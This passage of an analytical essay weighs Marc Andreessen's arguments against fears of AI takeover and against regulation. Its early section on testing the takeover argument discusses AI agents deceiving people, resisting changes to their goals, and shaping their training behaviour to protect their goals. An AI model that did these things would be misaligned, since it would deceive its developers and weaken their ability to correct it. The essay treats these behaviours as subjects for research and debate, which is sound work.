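Cowen (2023), in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, had also asked people worried about AI for a more convincing case. According to Mowshowitz, Cowen wanted something like a climate model, in which scientists use what they know about the physical world to estimate a range of possible temperatures. Mowshowitz thought no such model would persuade many people, because it would have to predict how systems smarter than us would use abilities we don't yet know about. People also doubted different steps of the argument, so he would have to build forty models to satisfy everyone. He offered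 to build one for any set of assumptions Cowen gave him.

That is a fair explanation of why the worriers had no model, but it doesn't give them a way to test their predictions. Someone who wants governments to restrict a technology should be able to say what evidence would change their mind. Yudkowsky's prediction is especially hard to check because if it came true, nobody would be alive to confirm it.

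The separate steps are easier to test. Researchers can put an AI agent in a situation where deceiving someone would help it finish its task, and count how often it deceives them. They can also tell it that its developers are about to change its goals and see how it responds. If capable agents kept accepting correction in realistic tests, even when they had plenty to gain by resisting, that would be evidence against the takeover argument, though not proof, because a later and more capable system might act differently.

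Andreessen's own claim needs a test too. Experiments can show whether he is wrong if deceiving people or resisting correction would count as having goals. But if no behaviour would count, because only living things can have goals, his claim is true by definition and we can't use it to predict what AI will do.

### Evidence since 2023

People who argue about takeover can now point to real incidents. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Ryan Greenblatt* is a commentary on Patel's later debate with a safety researcher about whether AI could rapidly improve itself. It cites as background recent cases of misalignment and hacking at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

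When an AI system pursues something its developers did not intend, that is evidence against the idea that software can only do what its owners want. It is much weaker evidence for takeover, because a system can use bad methods on a task without trying to gain lasting power. The takeover argument depends on a system that also resists correction or gathers resources so that it can keep pursuing its goal.

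A model that tried to protect its goals from further training would come closer to this. Developers adjust a model based on what it does during training, so a model that understood the process could choose its actions to influence what it becomes. Even then, the goals it protected might be the ones its developers wanted.

Andreessen had said on The Jordan Harbinger Show that he didn't expect AI to become autonomous, even if it reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean matching people at most mental work. Coding agents now plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision. He could reply that they still don't choose their own goals, and that this is what he meant by autonomy. But a system can pursue a goal it was given in ways that nobody intended.

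His more recent view that the world will be slow to change is a better reason for doubting the doomers, because it doesn't depend on what AI is made of. If companies and governments take years to hand important work over to AI, people will have more time to notice and fix failures. This argument is weaker for a system that can do damage over the internet without anyone adopting it.

His general picture of the technology seems to have changed less. In June 2026 he talked about AI with the writer Michael Malice, and according to the summary of their conversation, he described technological progress as one of humanity's most powerful tools for solving problems. Most people do use AI as a tool, and it has solved many problems for them, but a tool can still act towards a goal, as chess programs do.

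## Is fear of AI a moral panic, and should governments act on it?

Since Andreessen thinks AI can't threaten us, he has to explain why so many people think it can, including some of the scientists who built it. He blames a habit of panicking about new technology, the money some people can make from alarm, and a Californian subculture that he compares to a cult. He admits that questioning people's motives doesn't refute their arguments. But his case on policy depends heavily on these explanations, since governments have little reason to act on a fear if the people spreading it are hysterical or corrupt.

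### Earlier panics

Andreessen writes that every important technology, from electric lighting to the internet, has set off a moral panic. He relies on Pessimists Archive, a collection of old newspaper cuttings of people worrying about things like bicycles and the radio. It shows that educated people have often been frightened of things that turned out fine. In his notes on the essay, Jacobs asked whether anyone had ever correctly predicted harm from a technology and, if so, where those people were in the archive.

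Some people have been right to warn about a new technology. In 1925 Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that lead in petrol would slowly poison the public. Oil companies sold leaded petrol for decades anyway, and it harmed the brains of millions of children. A list of only failed warnings makes warnings look less reliable than they are.

If every important technology sets off a panic, whether it is safe or harmful, then we can't use panic to judge whether a technology is dangerous. Most inventions have still done much more good than harm, which is a reason to start out sceptical of fears about a new one. That record is less useful for judging the risk of extinction, because if a technology had killed everyone, nobody would be left to study it.

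Calling a fear a moral panic also assumes an answer about how big the danger is, because a panic is a fear out of proportion to its danger. In 1994, the sociologists Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda listed volatility among their criteria for moral panics, meaning that a panic flares up suddenly and then usually dies down. Fear of AI did flare up in the spring of 2023. But in May 2026, a16z's introduction to Andreessen's conversation with Rogan still mentioned "growing public fear around automation and surveillance". Three years of growing concern doesn't look much like a panic, though the concern could still be mistaken.

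### Baptists and bootleggers

Bruce Yandle, who had worked at the US Federal Trade Commission, published his theory of bootleggers and Baptists in 1983. His example was a law that closes liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support it on moral grounds, and bootleggers gain because drinkers have nowhere else to buy liquor that day. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to pass the law, which the bootleggers cannot provide. Andreessen uses Prohibition as his example and adds that the bootleggers usually win.

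Andreessen thinks the bootleggers of AI are chief executives who would make more money if the government licensed a few companies and kept everyone else out. Suppose a licence requires $20 million a year of testing and legal work. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.2% of it on the licence, while a start-up with $10 million couldn't afford one. The large company might therefore welcome the rule despite the cost, which is how regulatory capture can happen. Altman had suggested licensing to the Senate three weeks before the essay came out, though he also told the senators that new rules shouldn't hold back smaller companies or open-source developers.

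Andreessen's main example of capture is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. He says reformers wanted to break up the banks that were "too big to fail", but the big banks co-opted the law and are now much larger. The big banks have grown, but so has the economy. JPMorgan Chase's assets grew by about 70% between 2008 and 2022, while the US economy grew by about 75% before adjusting for inflation. Compliance is a heavier burden for small banks, but the act also led to stricter capital requirements for the largest ones, which they would have been unlikely to seek.

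We can test the theory on AI with SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in 2024. It would have made the developers of the most expensive models take precautions against catastrophic misuse and accidents. a16z, OpenAI, Google and Meta all campaigned against it, and the governor vetoed it. If the big companies had been using fear to get themselves regulated, they should have supported it. Andreessen could answer that a company may want a licence that keeps out its rivals and still oppose a law that could make it pay damages. That's fair, but then his suspicion applies only to particular rules, and we have to check who gains from each one.

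He goes further and says that anyone who receives a salary or grants "to foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger too. One of the links supporting this charge goes to a Stanford page about a report on AI's progress and risks. Jacobs objected that the researchers had found many benefits as well as some causes for concern. Besides, people who study a danger nearly always get paid for it. We don't conclude that oncologists made up cancer because they earn their living from it. But oncologists might exaggerate how much money their field needs, and so might AI safety researchers.

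Andreessen does worse on this test than most of the people he applies it to, because his firm, a16z, owns parts of AI companies. Thompson told him on Stratechery that he had mostly avoided interviewing venture capitalists because they find it hard not to "talk their book", or promote what they own. Andreessen joked that Thompson's other guests were no different, and said he tried not to bring up specific companies because his firm is a regulated investment adviser. Not naming companies does little to reduce the conflict of interest when he is arguing for the whole industry. He also said that his public statements have to be palatable to the people who rely on him. Disconnect, a newsletter critical of the technology industry, pointed out that a16z had been one of the biggest boosters of cryptocurrency before it turned to AI.

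A financial stake is a good reason to check someone's claims, but it doesn't make them false. It matters most when readers can't check the claims themselves and have to decide whom to trust. Readers can check Andreessen's claims about jobs against employment figures and ignore his investments. There is much less to look up about extinction, so his interests matter more there, as do those of the people who run AI companies.

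### The cult and the airstrikes

Andreessen argues that AI doomers are an apocalyptic cult by taking Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief in a coming transformation after which everything will be different, and inserting their beliefs in square brackets. His own beliefs would fit almost as well. He too expects AI to transform society, perhaps into a "material utopia", if people make the right choice now. "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which he published in October 2023, calls AI a "philosopher's stone" and contains the phrase "We believe" 113 times, according to Fortune (2023). Andreessen's religious language isn't evidence that AI can't cure diseases, and the same reasoning applies to the doomers' predictions.

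Jacobs made a similar objection, even though he sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone. He wrote that shouting that people are in a cult doesn't answer the question of whether they are right. This was a little unfair to Andreessen, who separately argues that AI isn't alive and so wants nothing, but the cult comparison doesn't strengthen that argument.

Where the worry came from might affect how much weight to give to the number of people who share it. If a hundred researchers all picked up the argument from Yudkowsky and his friends, their agreement means less than if each had reached it alone. But the worry has spread well beyond that circle. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024), and the median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5%,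 which is far from the certainty of a doomsday sect. Only about 15% of the people they contacted replied, and experts in AI aren't necessarily good at forecasting.

*Marc Andreessen on Why Artificial Intelligence Will Be Hugely Beneficial*, a listener's account of the interview, reports that Andreessen repeated to Roberts his most serious charge, that the doomers advocate violence. The charge is based on Yudkowsky's TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, which proposed an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for armies. Governments would track specialised AI chips and cap the computing power used for training. Yudkowsky wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, the allies should be willing to destroy the cluster by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

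Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* reported that Yudkowsky wanted to threaten such countries with nuclear weapons. Andreessen's essay likewise lists "nuclear strikes on unregulated AI" among doomers' beliefs. Yudkowsky hadn't proposed this. Two days after the article appeared, and more than two months before Andreessen published his essay, Yudkowsky explained that he meant a conventional strike, and that the nuclear risk came from how the other country might retaliate.

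Still, Yudkowsky did advocate force, and many people could die if it led to a war. He admitted that bombing a country that had never signed the treaty would be extraordinary, though he cited Israel's 1981 attack on an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent. He rejects violence by individuals. In a later essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he argues that people can live with the force behind a law because they know in advance how to avoid it. He adds that attacking one company or researcher wouldn't work, because other companies would buy the same chips and carry on.

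Yudkowsky's proposed treaty is different from a cult murder, even if the treaty is much too dangerous. Someone who believes the world is about to end might ignore him and attack somebody. People who warn about AI therefore have good reason to condemn such attacks, but the risk of violence doesn't affect whether their warning is true.

### The price of caution

Andreessen says the doomers want precautions because he can't rule out a catastrophe. This describes people who think the risk is small and still want governments to act, but not Yudkowsky, who thinks everyone dying is the most likely result. In the manifesto, Andreessen calls the precautionary principle deeply immoral and says people invented it to stop civilian nuclear power. That history is doubtful, since the principle is usually traced to West German environmental law of the 1970s, where air pollution was a major concern. But nuclear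 power is a good example of the harm excessive caution can do.

After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany decided to close its nuclear plants sooner, and it burned more coal in their place. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. Those deaths got much less attention than a reactor accident would have. Andreessen thinks slowing AI down would also cause deaths, on a larger scale, by delaying medicines and other inventions. He calls such deaths "a form of murder" in the manifesto.

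The precautionary principle is a bad rule, because nobody can prove that holding a technology back is safe either. But people who want to slow AI down can argue for it without that rule, by comparing the deaths a delay would cause with the deaths it would prevent. Suppose a year's delay would postpone medicines that could have saved a million people. About eight billion people are alive, so the delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than one in 8,000.

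This argument for caution works only if the delay reduces the chance. If researchers learned nothing useful in the extra year, or another country carried on, a million people would have died for nothing. It is also easy to make up a one-in-8,000 chance of almost anything, so anyone who uses this argument needs some evidence for the number. Andreessen was asking for that evidence when he said the fear wasn't testable.

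Trial and error works for nuclear power because even the worst reactor accident in history, at Chernobyl, left the rest of the world able to learn from it. It would not work for an AI accident that killed everyone, so someone who thinks such an accident is possible can favour building reactors quickly and AI slowly without being inconsistent.

### Misuse, open models and China

Andreessen proposes enforcing existing laws against criminals and terrorists who use AI. Hacking the Pentagon and making a bioweapon are already crimes, and he says he knows of no proposed bad use of AI that is legal. If somebody thinks of one, governments can ban it. He also wants to use AI for defence. To deal with fake videos, for example, he suggests people attach a cryptographic signature to real ones, so that anyone can check where a video came from.

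This is sensible for fraud and most hacking, where victims can recover and the threat of prison deters some people. It is less convincing for bioweapons. Murder is illegal everywhere, yet governments also control who can get explosives and dangerous germs, because punishing a terrorist afterwards doesn't undo the deaths. Defence can also be too slow. Scientists designed a Covid vaccine within days of getting the virus's genetic sequence, but it took nearly a year to test it and start giving it to the public. AI might shorten that, but people would still have to run the trials and make the doses.

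Andreessen thinks trying to control AI itself is hopeless, because it is only mathematics and code and will soon be everywhere, like air. He says stopping it would take a world government that monitored every computer. That was an exaggeration in 2023, because training the most powerful models took thousands of specialised chips, nearly all of them designed by Nvidia. A government can find a building full of those chips more easily than it can search every laptop, and Yudkowsky's proposed treaty relies on this. But as training methods improve, people can build the same model with fewer chips, which is why Yudkowsky wanted the cap on computing power to keep falling. Enforcing a ban might therefore require more surveillance over time, closer to what Andreessen describes.

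Andreessen also wants no legal restrictions on open-source AI. Students and small companies can study and adapt a model that anyone can download, so they don't have to depend on a few large firms. But nobody can recall a model after releasing it, and users can often remove its safeguards with a little more training. If the model turns out to help people make weapons, the developer can't do much about it.

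Andreessen's support for open source is also hard to reconcile with his other main aim of keeping China from winning. He calls Chinese dominance of AI the single greatest risk, and borrows Ronald Reagan's Cold War strategy of "We win, they lose". Yet Chinese companies can download an open American model as easily as American companies can. In March 2024 he suggested on X that this hardly mattered, because he assumed China was already getting nightly downloads of the American laboratories' research and code. If China does have that access, it is much harder to see how America could stay ahead by building faster.

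In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a powerful reasoning model that anyone could download. Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment" and "a profound gift to the world". Both descriptions are reasonable, but they are hard to reconcile if the point of the race is to keep Chinese AI from spreading.

Andreessen's claims about the Chinese government's intentions are better supported. Three days after the EconTalk episode came out, China published rules that required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". But those rules also show that China was willing to restrict its own AI companies, so regulating American companies would not have guaranteed that America lost to China.

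How you feel about the race with China mostly depends on whether you think people will keep control of AI. If they will, it matters a lot which government has the best systems, and a16z's *America Needs More Techno-Optimism* (2024) presents American leadership as necessary for a safer world. If they might not, the country that wins could lose control first. Yudkowsky thought the United States would have to convince China that it wasn't seeking an advantage, and he considered anyone who talked of an arms race a fool. Andreessen's policy would make an agreement on those terms almost impossible.

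### One dial for everything

Mowshowitz discussed his "Dial of Progress" theory with Roberts on EconTalk. It tries to explain why clever people made arguments like Andreessen's. According to the theory, people act as if society had a single dial, with growth and invention at one end and stagnation at the other, and treat every dispute as a vote on which way to turn it. Someone who thinks regulators have already turned it much too far towards stagnation will then oppose any restriction on AI, whatever the arguments about AI in particular.

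The theory fits the manifesto well. Fortune reported that Andreessen attacked social responsibility, "trust and safety" (the work of policing harmful content online), and people's doubts about technology in general. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, Horowitz warned listeners to be careful when somebody cites a problem with a new technology as a reason to stop it. That is good advice about most technologies, but it doesn't help identify the exceptions.

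Mowshowitz agrees with Andreessen on much else, including nuclear power and the need to build more houses, and he wants more progress on nearly everything except the most powerful AI. Such selective restriction is possible. Governments banned leaded petrol without banning cars, and they phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer while people kept buying refrigerators.

But there is some sense in thinking about politics as a single dial. An agency that Congress set up to prevent extinction might end up approving every medical chatbot, and politicians who win votes by restricting one technology may look for another to restrict. Someone who expects governments to be bad at telling dangerous inventions from useful ones might reasonably want them to restrict fewer inventions. Like Baptists and bootleggers, the Dial of Progress is a theory about motives. It may explain why arguments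 about extinction don't move Andreessen, but it can't show that they should.

### From the essay to Washington

In August 2025 Andreessen's firm, a16z, helped launch Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections. It started with more than $100 million in commitments and opposed candidates who wanted strict state laws on AI. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. In 2023 Andreessen had suspected the heads of leading AI companies of wanting regulation, but Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, was another of the super PAC's main backers.

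Yandle's theory fits this coalition just as well. Some of its supporters sincerely believe that regulation will cause deaths, and others stand to make money if regulation fails. Andreessen plausibly belongs to both groups. He has long said that supporting markets is different from supporting business, and his essay does oppose protection for big AI companies. But he now invests in AI while advising the President on technology, which gives him the kind of influence in Washington that he warned about. The subject has also changed a little. CSIS described its June 2026 interview with him as an attempt to ask who will bear the losses from AI and what governments and companies must do to make them "survivable".

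The laws Andreessen feared have turned out to be fairly mild. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, make large developers publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. Neither requires a licence. The main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so most start-ups are exempt from them, whereas a cartel would want rules that burden start-ups. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, or 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company covered. Companies can still reasonably complain that fifty different state laws would be a nuisance, and that a start-up would find them harder to follow than Google would.

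Anthropic is probably the best test of whether warnings about AI serve the companies that give them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, and the company supported SB 53 while other developers lobbied for weaker rules. The law applies to Anthropic but not to most of the start-ups that might compete with it, so a company that only wanted to restrict its rivals had little reason to support it. But Anthropic was already publishing its own safety policy, so complying required little extra work, and a reputation for caution can be good for business.

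Many of the people who worry most about extinction also criticise Anthropic for competing to build advanced AI while warning that it could be catastrophic. Their criticism is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety campaigners simply provide cover for the big laboratories. But it supports something else Andreessen wrote in 2023, that readers should judge the people who build AI and warn about it by their actions instead of their words.
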